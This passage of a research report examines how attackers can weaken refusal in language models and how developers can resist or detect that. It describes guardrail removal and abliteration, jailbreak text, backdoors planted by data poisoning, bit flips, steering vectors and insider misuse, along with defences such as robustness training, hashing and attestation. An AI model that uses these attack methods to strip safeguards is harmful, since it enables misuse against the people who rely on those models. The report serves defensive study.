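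| Another customer on a shared GPU | Ordinary programs on the same card, and knowledge of the victim's model | A jailbreak, if the model is open to the public | A way to alter a model without permission to write to it | Filters, error correction, separation of customers |
| Customer offered a steering interface | A choice of vector or strength, but not the weights | A jailbreak | The whole effect, since steering is itself the small change | Filters, limits on steering, logs |
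| Supplier of altered weights | All the weights before delivery | Retraining, including with a hidden trigger | Little | The buyer's own tests and filters |
| Accident with no attacker | None | None | The harm itself | Filters, error correction, routine tests |

### People who hold open weights

RAND, an American research organization, warned AI companies in 2024 that a thief who obtained their weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Anyone who downloads an open model already has that ability, because they can read and rewrite every weight in it.

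Removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but it became far easier and more popular in 2026, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The same developer reported removing the guardrails from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Users need much less skill when someone else has already published an altered model.

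Such a person may not even need a ready-made edit. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With the same short piece of text added to each request, and no change to its weights, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

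### Insiders and intruders

Someone with write access to a developer's servers could, in principle, weaken refusal for every customer at once. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret or unauthorized changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider national governments the most likely to attempt this kind of attack and insiders moderately likely. By insiders they mean engineers with direct access to the weights and executives, who can often override security controls. They consider ordinary criminals less likely to try, because stealing a model or holding data to ransom pays better.

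They expect most attackers to poison the training data instead of editing weights. In one experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off) in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. An attacker who poisons the data doesn't need to know which weights to change, because training changes them.

Insiders who want harmful help for themselves can more simply find an account without filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, without needing to take any weights, they could use one of the company's most capable models with no biological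 filter blocking its answers.

The security measures that companies and governments publish deal more with theft than with tampering. The ASL-3 precautions for more dangerous models that Anthropic described in May 2025 include limits on the data that can leave its network, formal control of changes, and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions. The limits on outgoing data would slow a thief copying terabytes of weights, but they don't stop someone from changing the weights in place. The two-person rule and the control of changes are more relevant to tampering. Anthropic designed these measures against non-state attackers, and its policy at the time placed sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, outside their scope.

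A list of controls from RAND recommends checking the weights regularly with checksums and digital signatures. But only two of its 19 entries on model weights are listed under integrity, which fits Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that the subject gets too little attention. NIST, the American standards institute, is developing security guidelines that name model weights as a component to protect and integrity as one of the aims.

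### Shared cards, steering and suppliers

The customer on a shared GPU has the least access of any attacker in the table. Lin and colleagues needed a shared memory bank and disabled error correction. To weaken refusal rather than just break the model, an attacker would also need to know which model the other customer was running and what its weights were. That is plausible if the victim uses an unmodified popular open model.

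The attacker's motive is probably different too. A person who wants instructions for something dangerous can run an open model at home. Altering someone else's copy makes sense for an attacker who wants to harm the owner's business or the people who rely on the model, since altering their own copy wouldn't do that.

A customer who can choose a steering vector or set its strength through an interface is in a similar position in one respect, because the provider keeps the weights and runs the software. No experiment described so far tested a commercial steering interface. Xiong and colleagues, who found that harmless-looking vectors weaken refusal, assumed that only the provider controlled the steering and that attackers could only send text, so their results give a cautious estimate of the risk. A customer who could pick any vector would be closer to the position of the researchers who steered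 with random ones. But the provider still sees every request and answer, can filter both, and can offer only vectors that it has tested.

Suppliers of altered weights can do anything that a holder of open weights can, and they have customers who trust them. A supplier who wants a hidden fault has no particular reason to keep the change small, since retraining can produce a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a related case in which an intruder trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one. They recommend that developers sign their weights and verify them at each stage. This helps a buyer who wants an exact copy of a known model, but it helps less with compressed or adapted versions, which differ from the original for legitimate reasons.

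Finally, safety behaviors can weaken by accident, through a random memory fault or a steering vector that reduces refusal as a side effect. No attacker is choosing between methods in these cases, so arguments about what an attacker would prefer do not apply.

### The argument from retraining

Skeptics can argue that none of the research on exact locations matters much for security. The people with most reason to disable refusal already hold the weights and can retrain them, which removes refusal at least as well as a precise edit does. A list of the neurons or bits on which refusal depends would therefore give them almost no advantage.

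The claim about who holds the weights is largely right for anyone who wants harmful help, because open models are now close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open model on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Someone who uses an open model gives up a few months of progress. But the claim is wrong for anyone who wants to change a model that other people use, and accidents involve no one who wants to make such a change.

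Whether every holder of the weights can retrain them depends on the size of the model. Running a model at 16 bits per weight takes two bytes of memory for each one. A common way of training it in full takes about 16, because the training software also has to store how each weight should change and a record of recent changes. For a model with eight billion weights, that is the difference between 16 and 128 gigabytes, and a hobbyist can rent the larger amount. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of three trillion weights:

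$3 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 6 \text{ terabytes}$ to run, and $3 \times 10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 48 \text{ terabytes}$ to train

That comes to about 75 and 600 cards with 80 gigabytes each. Lighter methods train only a small set of added weights, which avoids most of the extra memory, but they still need enough memory to hold the model itself. Most individuals therefore can't retrain or even run the largest open models, but anyone who can run one could probably find the means for light retraining.

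The last premise, that retraining works at least as well, needs more qualification. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined models whose developers had tried to make them resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Two attacks that involve no training got past these defenses. One edits refusal out of the model (the "abliteration" mentioned earlier), and the other uses only text. The researchers expect attackers to try such methods before fine-tuning because they require few resources. Someone with access to open weights might therefore get further by editing the model than by retraining it, at least if its defense was built only to resist retraining.

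This counts against the skeptics' premise but barely against their conclusion, because the edit that succeeded was broad. Removing a direction from the residual stream changes weights throughout the model and doesn't require knowing which neurons, heads or bits matter most. Interpretability research has evidently helped people remove refusal, but by finding the refusal direction rather than by producing precise maps of the model's components.

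Retraining can also add ability, which removing refusal cannot. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before releasing it. Disabling refusal in that model would make it comply with more requests but leave those skills reduced, whereas further training on suitable material might restore some of them. The same paper on fine-tuning defenses calls fine-tuning the "most expressive" class of attack for a similar reason. The skeptics are therefore right that precise localization adds little for people who hold open weights.

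### Quicker, harder to notice, or possible at all

The usual reply is that a small change has advantages over retraining, one of which is that it may be quicker. Speed matters little to someone who holds open weights, since existing methods already take minutes and nobody is waiting to catch them. It matters more to an intruder who expects to be discovered, and altering a few numbers takes less time than replacing several terabytes.

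A small change may also be harder to notice. Banerjee and Aarne disagree, and rank direct edits to weights as a lower-priority threat because they are easy to detect. Their two examples are setting many weights to zero, which leaves the zeros behind, and adding random noise, which raises the model's prediction error above the level the developer recorded during training. Both examples involve broad, careless damage. The bit flips that Coalson and colleagues chose, at most 25 per model, did not leave many zeros behind and only slightly reduced the models' abilities. A rise in prediction error might still reveal such changes, but it would be less obvious.

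The size of a change to a stored file hardly affects whether it is detected. A checksum is a short number computed from a whole file, and altering a single bit almost certainly alters the checksum. A developer who compares checksums regularly will notice a 25-bit edit as surely as a complete replacement. Keeping the change small helps an attacker only if nobody compares checksums, or if the change affects the copy in a GPU's memory and not the file. A provider that sends its own model a hundred harmful requests every day would also see it stop refusing, however few weights were responsible.

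The strongest point in the reply is that small changes are sometimes possible where retraining is not. A customer on a shared card can't run a training job on somebody else's model, nor can a customer with a steering interface, and a memory fault involves no training. In these cases, whether the model still refuses depends largely on which bits change and how many, or on which vector is chosen, so knowledge of fragile sites matters a great deal, as much to defenders as to attackers. But in these cases an attacker also has the least access to the information needed, and the provider's filters are most likely to be running.

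### Laboratory conditions and deployed systems

The experiments make several assumptions that favor the attacker. In all of them, the researchers knew the weights, which they used to compute refusal directions, rank neurons, choose bits, and check whether the change had worked. An outsider also knows the weights of a popular open model that a company hosts unaltered, but not those of a model the company has fine-tuned privately, let alone a closed model.

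The models were also small by current standards. The largest had about 70 billion weights and many had seven or eight billion, including all three that Xiong and colleagues steered. Kimi K3.1 Pro is some 40 times larger than the largest. It isn't clear whether size makes a model more or less robust to these changes. A larger model might have more redundant ways to refuse. But the trait vectors that Li and colleagues tested did more damage in the larger Qwen models than in the smallest, and refusal in the 70-billion-weight Llama model still failed after Kazemi and colleagues overrode one neuron, though the model also lost much of its ability. Two or three results like these aren't enough to extrapolate to three trillion weights.

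It is realistic to assume that an attacker could share hardware with a small model, but doubtful for a large one. A model that fills 75 cards leaves little room on any of them for a second customer, and a provider that has paid for that many has good reason to use them for its own work. The more likely victim is a company that rents part of one card to run a modest open model. Such a company is also less likely to run separate filters, so its model's trained refusal may be its only safeguard.

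Most tests consisted of one harmful request and one answer, with no filter and often no system prompt. Real use involves long conversations, standing instructions and tools, and the limited evidence suggests that these can strengthen or weaken safety behaviors. In Marbut and colleagues' work, safety instructions in the system prompt made expert-level steering less effective, and reasoning that a model had written before steering began partly protected it. But a long conversation gives a weakened model more chances to comply with a harmful request. An agent can also do harm through its actions without writing an answer that a judge would flag.

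### Closed frontier models

Some of the findings probably carry over to closed models. As far as outsiders can tell, these are also large neural networks that learned to refuse through training, and flipping an exponent bit changes a number the same way in any of them. Changes in weights can disrupt refusal in every well-studied open model, so it would be surprising if closed models were immune.

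The exact locations of safety-related weights almost certainly don't carry over from one model to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. This worry is reasonable for jailbreaks, since the same text can go to any model, but much weaker for weights, because a neuron's position in one model means nothing in another that was trained separately. Li and colleagues found that even within a single model, the safety region moved when they changed the list of harmful requests.

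An outsider also has to get past the company's other defenses, which include filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and controls on access to the weights. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low. That category would presumably cover an employee who secretly gave a model bad aims, but a low risk there doesn't guarantee a low risk from narrower edits, such as one that only stops a model from refusing.

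Nobody outside the companies knows whether refusal in the strongest closed models depends on one direction or many, how many changed bits it would withstand, or how often operators check the weights in memory against the originals. The experiments on neurons, steering and bit flips described above all used open models, and only the developers of closed models have the weights needed to repeat them on those models. The gap in ability between open and closed models is also uncertain. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their lead longer than three months and an intrusion more valuable.

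## Training models so that safety does not rest on a few parts

A developer can try to make refusal survive internal damage by damaging the model during training and rewarding it for refusing anyway. Most methods of this kind fit one formula. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\delta$ for a simulated change to the model, training searches for weights that keep this sum small:

$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta, \delta)\right] + \lambda\, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$

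The first term is the average error in refusing harmful requests while the change is in place. The second term is the error on harmless requests, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Without the second term, training could succeed by producing a model that refuses everything. The methods differ mainly in $\delta$, which can switch off heads or neurons, shift activations or alter weights. A model learns to withstand the changes used in training, so the most informative tests use other changes.

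### Attention heads that drop out at random

In August 2025, Huang and colleagues showed that removing a few dozen attention heads broke refusal, and they proposed a remedy in the same paper. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on 256 harmful instructions, along with harmless ones. At each step, they dropped each head with a probability of one half on the harmful instructions and doubled the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the total about the same. They kept all the heads on for the harmless instructions, which made up 80% of the training objective.

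If training independently drops each attention head half the time, a model whose refusal depends on one head will fail to refuse on half of the training steps with harmful prompts. Training therefore strongly favors developing other ways to refuse. If any one of ten heads is enough, refusal fails only when all ten are dropped, about once in 1,024 of those steps.

After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads in order of importance. The models also resisted jailbreaks better. Four automated jailbreaks had succeeded against Llama-2, Llama-3 and the older Qwen model on 38% to 100% of requests, and none now succeeded on more than 2%. The newer Qwen model still gave harmful answers to 21% of requests under one jailbreak and 8% under another. The cost was small. The largest drop on any of seven ability tests was 2.5 points, and refusals of harmless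 requests that sound dangerous rose by 2 points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models. (Llama-2 already refused 79% of them.)

The jailbreaks were not part of the training, so they are a fair test of whether the benefit generalizes. But the comparisons are with the original models, so they don't separate the effect of dropping heads from the effect of extra refusal training. The internal test is narrower because it removed the same kind of component that was dropped during training. Spreading refusal over more heads also may not protect it if the refusal direction is removed, since the heads may share that direction.

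### Neurons that take over from other neurons

SafeNeuron, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026, applies a similar idea to neurons. It identifies the neurons that matter most for safety and freezes them during preference training, so that other neurons have to learn safe behavior too. (One of the localization methods that Li and colleagues compared is also called SafeNeuron.)

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared SafeNeuron with their own method. The table gives attack success rates after removal of the neurons most responsible for refusal.

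| Model | No defense | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

SafeNeuron removed most of the vulnerability, but a substantial part remained. It also lowered the Llama model's accuracy on four ordinary tasks by 5 to 9 points, compared with 1 to 3 for NeuronGuard. A rival team ran this comparison using SafeNeuron's default settings, so SafeNeuron's own developers might have got better results.

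NeuronGuard differs mainly in updating its list of neurons. Every 200 training steps, it fits a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and switches off the 5% of neurons that the classifier relies on most. The model then has to refuse without them. The safety part of the objective is

$L_{\text{refuse}}(\text{intact}) + L_{\text{refuse}}(\text{neurons off}) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{off}} \,\|\, p_{\text{intact}})$

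where the last term measures how far the damaged model's word probabilities depart from the intact model's. As other neurons learn to support refusal, the next search finds them and switches them off in turn. When Gao and colleagues used SafeNeuron's fixed list instead, the success rate in Llama rose from 4% to 29%. A list made before training evidently goes out of date as the model changes.

NeuronGuard also kept five prompt-based jailbreaks to success rates of 1% or less, although it had trained only on plain harmful requests. The researchers report that it also withstood two attacks designed with full knowledge of the defense. But both attacks remove neurons, as the training did, so they are little evidence that the defense would withstand an override like Kazemi and colleagues'. The paper's mathematical guarantee doesn't show this either, because it assumes that an attacker makes only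 limited changes to safety neurons and that each neuron can be exploited independently of the others.

The near-zero success rates could also partly reflect excessive caution. The four ordinary tasks were judging the tone of film reviews, sorting news by topic, judging grammar and solving school mathematics. A model could do well on all of them and still refuse every harmless question that mentions a weapon or a drug.

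### Experts that training can bypass

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, argue that ordinary safety fine-tuning of these models can reduce training error by sending harmful requests to experts that already refuse, without correcting the experts that produce harmful answers. They tested this by fine-tuning all of OLMoE's weights and then making the model process jailbreak prompts with the routing from before fine-tuning. The share of harmless answers fell from 99–100% to 54–61%, compared with 10–47% for the original model. Part of the improvement had therefore come from the new routing, but the experts had clearly changed as well.

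Their own method, RASA, starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim: a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. For each expert $e$ they compute

$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{plain request})$

and treat the experts with the largest differences as critical for safety. Training then alternates between two steps. It holds the router fixed and teaches only those experts to refuse, and then holds the experts fixed and teaches the router to treat the jailbreak version like the plain one. With the original routing restored, RASA's share of harmless answers fell only to 94–96%.

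After training on three jailbreaks together, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless answers to 98–100% of new harmful requests using the same jailbreaks. Their scores on general ability hardly fell, but their refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 17% to 24% for OLMoE and from 5% to 24% for Qwen. Fine-tuning all the weights led to far higher refusal rates on these requests, between 50% and 97%.

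Protection against unfamiliar jailbreaks was uneven. Training on one jailbreak helped against others in several cases, as Liang and colleagues conclude, but the Qwen model trained only on persuasive prompts gave harmless answers to 0% and 6% of requests under the other two jailbreaks, compared with 4% under each before training. Results were more encouraging for an attack designed with knowledge of RASA, which succeeded on 12% of requests to OLMoE, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning. In long conversations with an adaptive attacker, about half of the attempts still succeeded, even after additional training for such conversations.

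RASA makes refusal less dependent on routing, but safety still depends on a small share of the experts. Resetting the repaired experts (10–15% of those in each layer) to their original weights lowered the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%.

### Adversarial training on activations

The methods above switch parts off. Adversarial training instead searches for the most damaging change within some limit and teaches the model to refuse despite it:

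$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta, h + \delta)$

Two versions of this idea date from 2024. CAT disturbs the vectors the model looks up for its input tokens, and LAT disturbs activations deeper in the network. Researchers moved from prompts to activations because searching for a damaging vector takes far less computation than searching for a damaging text. DeepRefusal, from 2025, removes the refusal direction at random layers and positions during training.

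Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, object that these methods mostly defend the existing refusal mechanism. They borrow a principle from engineering, that a safety system should default to blocking when part of it breaks. (Coalson also led the bit-flip study described earlier.) Their training runs in ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that currently controls refusal, adds it to the list and teaches the model to refuse with every listed direction removed. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the removal is

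$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$

which extends the earlier removal of one direction to several at once. On harmless requests nothing is missing, and the model learns to stay close to its original answers.

The table compares the methods on Llama-3-8B. The first column averages attack success rates over six jailbreaks, and the next column averages them over two ways of finding and removing a refusal direction. The last column gives the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

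| Training | Jailbreaks | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.9% | 92.5% | 98% |
| CAT | 3.0% | 6.8% | 18% |
| LAT | 2.0% | 37.5% | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.8% | 26.8% | 70% |
| Coalson and Hong | 0.5% | 8.5% | 92% |

All four methods did well against jailbreaks, but their results differ widely when a refusal direction is removed. CAT looks best on this second test, even though its training never removed such a direction. However, it also made the model refuse 82% of the harmless requests. Results from one model are also weak evidence about other models. LAT's protection against jailbreaks carried over poorly to the removal of a direction in this model and in Gemma-2-2B, but it worked almost perfectly in Gemma-2-9B.

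Coalson and Hong's method has the best balance in the table between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Its advantage on harmless requests is probably somewhat inflated, because they trained on 200 other requests from XSTest, the collection used to test it. Across five models, the average success rate of jailbreaks was 1.6%, against 2.1% for LAT, a difference that could be due to chance. The balance also depends on $\lambda$. In Gemma-2-2B, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 removed most of the over-refusal with little loss of safety. The share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 41% to 95%, while the attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 1.8%.

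Further tests on Llama-3-8B give some evidence of real redundancy. Removing all ten directions found during training raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that removed just the latest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%, although several of those directions could also trigger refusal. Redundancy evidently requires that each direction still produce refusal when the others are missing.

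The redundancy has limits. The 8.5% in the table averages 0% for one way of finding a refusal direction and 17% for the other, so the finished model probably relied partly on a direction outside the ten. The same model gave harmful answers to more than 80% of requests under one kind of attack absent from its training. That rate was 5.5% or less for the three Gemma and Qwen models, so not every model trained this way has this weakness.

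It is also unclear whether extra refusal directions would help against bit flips. In Coalson and colleagues' Vicuna model, refusal failed even though the refusal direction stayed active. A model with several refusal directions might fail in the same way, with all of them still active.

### Training against later training

Tamper-resistant training applies the same reasoning to someone who retrains the model. Here the simulated change is a short training run that tries to undo the safeguard. If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the developer minimizes

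$\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda\, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$

so that the model stays safe after the attack and useful before it. TAR, introduced in 2024, is the best-known method of this type. Later methods look for weights at which safety changes little when the weights move slightly.

That last aim covers only changes that are small in value. A model can tolerate slight changes to all its weights and still fail when a flipped exponent bit makes one of them enormous.

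Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, even if it is hard to bring out. They cite a 2025 evaluation by Qi and colleagues, which found that later training routinely undoes safeguards on open models. The 2026 evaluation of fine-tuning defenses described in the previous section is stronger evidence against the approach, because the attacks that got past those defenses involved no training. The designers of those defenses had prepared the models for one way of changing weights, and the protection didn't extend to others.

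### Removing the knowledge

Every method described so far leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and trains the model to withhold it. If the model lacks that knowledge, an attacker gains much less by disabling refusal.

The simplest way to do this is to leave the relevant texts out of the training data. Developers can also confine what the model learns from those texts to one set of weights during pretraining, then delete those weights. Both approaches require training from scratch. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models.

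REX adds eight new experts to each layer. They begin as copies of the experts that are most active on dangerous text relative to ordinary text, much as RASA picks experts by a difference in activity. Training on text about biological or cyber threats then updates only the new experts, while training on ordinary text updates only the old ones and can't route text to the new ones. The router learns to send each kind of text to its own experts. Because the old experts are no longer trained on dangerous text, they gradually lose much of their knowledge of it. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts from the public version and can keep a full version for authorized researchers.

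Deletion alone leaves much of the dangerous knowledge in the model, so a cleanup step then alters the remaining weights so that dangerous text produces scrambled activations. The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons. Guessing scores 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5-35B | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
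| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Deleted, then cleaned up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Developer trains the full version further, then deletes | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Someone trains the public version further | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

The further training used 250 million tokens of general instructions, without life-science material. Jin and colleagues emphasize the fourth row, where REX did much better on Qwen3.5 than the strongest earlier method, under which the score climbed from 44.1% to 78.3%. But in that row the new experts were still attached during training, and only the developer can train the model that way. The last row applies to an open model after its release, and much of the knowledge came back in that case.

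In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the knowledge returned almost exactly to its level before the cleanup, as if the training had undone the cleanup but not the deletion. This fits the researchers' argument that changes to shared weights are easy to reverse. After the same training, REX still ended about 16 points below cleanup alone, so deleting the experts had a lasting effect. The tests don't show how much knowledge would return after training on dangerous material.

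Removal also weakens harmless knowledge, because dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology. Refusal training largely avoids this problem. On exam subjects close to the removed material, such as medicine and biology, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after cleanup alone. On all other subjects, it scored 83.2% and 84.2%. A medical student would get less help from the public version than a model trained to refuse dangerous requests could provide. The cyber version of Gemma 4 fell from 71.4% to 53.6% on school mathematics, though further training restored most of the loss.

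A developer may gain little by leaving material out of training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% and doubled its failure rate. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations.

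Hacking skill may be especially hard to remove because it relies on the same ability to read code and find errors that makes a model useful to programmers. REX lowered scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to between 26% and 29%, but those questions test knowledge of attacks, and a model could do badly on them and still work out an attack from code it is given. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, refusal is the only safeguard built into the weights against misuse of the remaining hacking skill, and Struppek and colleagues bypassed it by adding a short text.

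## Detecting and blocking tampering while a model runs

Safety training can make refusal harder to break, but it doesn't reveal whether someone has changed the model afterwards. To detect such changes, an operator needs to check the stored weights, the activations or the model's behavior while the model is in use. The table shows what each check can detect, provided that nobody has tampered with the check itself.

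| Check | Altered file | Bit flip in GPU memory | Added steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file before loading | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated hash of the weights in memory | Yes | Yes, at the next check | No |
| Fixed test input with a known result | Nearly always | Mostly | Only if the software also steers the test |
| Limits on the size of weights | Only values outside the limits | Only values outside the limits | No |
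| Test prompts scored for harm | If refusal fails on those prompts | If refusal fails on those prompts | If refusal fails on those prompts |
| Outside classifier | Harmful text, but not its cause | Harmful text, but not its cause | Harmful text, but not its cause |
| Detector reading activations | Uncertain | Uncertain | Mostly familiar directions |

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Even a simple checksum can expose a single changed bit. Suppose a file holds the values 12, 200, 45 and 7, and the checksum is the remainder when their sum is divided by 256. The sum is 264, so the checksum is 8. If one bit flips and 45 becomes 109, the checksum becomes 72, which doesn't match the recorded 8. A single flip always changes this checksum, but two flips can cancel out. If a second flip changed 200 to 136, the checksum would return to 8.

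Security software therefore uses cryptographic hashes, which mix the bits so thoroughly that nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, so the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in $2^{256}$. The developer signs the hash with a private key so that an intruder can't replace both the file and its recorded hash undetected. A user recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key.

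These checks raise practically no false alarms, but the developer has to sign each fine-tuned or compressed version separately.

The main drawback of hashing a model's weights is the time it takes. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) report in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes. At that rate, one processor would need hours to hash a six-terabyte model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

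Gan and Ghodsi want operators to verify a model every time they load it, partly because insiders can tamper with stored copies. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. Their system hashes the model on the GPU using a Merkle tree. It splits the model into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left. A GPU can process many blocks at once, and the system was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. At that speed, the 26-second check would take about a tenth of a second.

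Sentry detects only tampering that happens before the weights reach GPU memory, so it would miss a later change like the one in Eclypsium's demonstration. Hashing the weights again in GPU memory would catch such a change at the next check. Spoczynski and Melara say GPU hashing takes under a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require a card that reads more than a terabyte per second.

An operator cannot detect tampering with activations by hashing the weights, however often the check is repeated, because a steering vector changes activations and leaves every weight unchanged. Activations also differ for every text, so there is no single correct value to record.

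An intruder who controls the operating system can also make the checking program report the expected hash. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The processor hashes what it loads into a protected area and signs the result with a key that the operating system can't read, so someone elsewhere can verify it. If the hash also covers the software that runs the model, it should expose added steering code, which a hash of the weights alone would miss. But attestation only describes the machine at the moment of measurement, so a bit that flips afterward goes undetected until the next measurement.

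Spoczynski and Melara's October 2025 framework had working GPU hashing, but attestation covering both the processor and the GPU was still partly planned. It depended on a forthcoming Intel feature that extends the protected area to the GPU.

### Clean copies and fixed test inputs

Comparing every weight with a clean copy would find any change, but moving that much data is slow, and the stored copy may itself be damaged. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reduces the work by running the same text through the running model and the clean copy, finding the layer where their activations begin to differ, and then comparing hashes only for weights in that area.

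They also propose a method for operators without a clean copy. It slightly strengthens and weakens each layer's contribution and measures how much the model's prediction error changes. The error tends to change far more when the adjusted layer is damaged. The alarm threshold rises with the number of layers to limit false alarms. This method can identify a damaged layer but not the faulty weight. It would probably miss flips that leave prediction error almost normal, which may include those Coalson and colleagues chose.

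In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) describe a less demanding check that runs a fixed input through the model and compares the last layer's output, number by number, with a reference recorded when the model was intact. The check needs to store only this reference, which takes up less than a kilobyte. They tested it by injecting 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. With a test input of 200 tokens, the check caught 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips, and running it after every answer increased running time by 1% to 7.7%. With 1,000 tokens, it caught 96.8% to 99.9% but increased running time by as much as 29%.

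The bit flips that the check missed were mostly in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text. The check also detected every set of 5 to 25 flips chosen by two published attacks on refusal. That test used only one small Llama model, but the result plausibly extends to others because such flips tend to change weights a lot.

Tahmasivand and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. It should be zero if the hardware repeats the calculation exactly, but GPU software may add numbers in a different order when the workload changes, which alters the last digits of the result. An operator would then have to tolerate small differences and might miss some small faults.

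Karamat and colleagues object that one fixed input may not exercise every weight. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, none of which were among the ten tested. If the router sends none of the test input to a damaged expert, the output doesn't change.

When a check fails, the simplest remedy is to reload the model from a verified copy. LM-Fix can instead locate the damaged rows and columns of a weight matrix and calculate the original values from redundant data, which increases memory use by 2% to 5%. This repair is more than 100 times as fast as a full reload. Neither remedy stops whatever caused the fault. The LM-Fix paper argues that occasional checks are enough, because inducing a useful bit flip in GPU memory took about 30 hours per memory bank in the 2025 experiment. GPUThor's much higher flip rates have since weakened that argument.

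### Limits on weights and activations

An operator can also try to make a fault harmless without finding it. Coalson and colleagues tested two such defenses against their bit flips, each on three models. One moves any activation outside the range seen on ordinary text to the nearest edge of that range. The other does the same for weights before each answer, using each layer's original minimum and maximum.

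| Model | No defense | Activations clamped | Weights clipped | Weights clipped, attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 94.3% | 94.3% | 12.6% | 67.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 1.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 80.5% | 81.1% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| Average attack success rate | 87.2% | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |

Clamping activations had no effect, probably because language models normally produce a few very large activations. Suppose most activations in a layer stay below 2 but a few reach 300. The limit must be at least 300 to leave normal activations unchanged, so a damaged activation can rise from 2 to 200 without being clamped.

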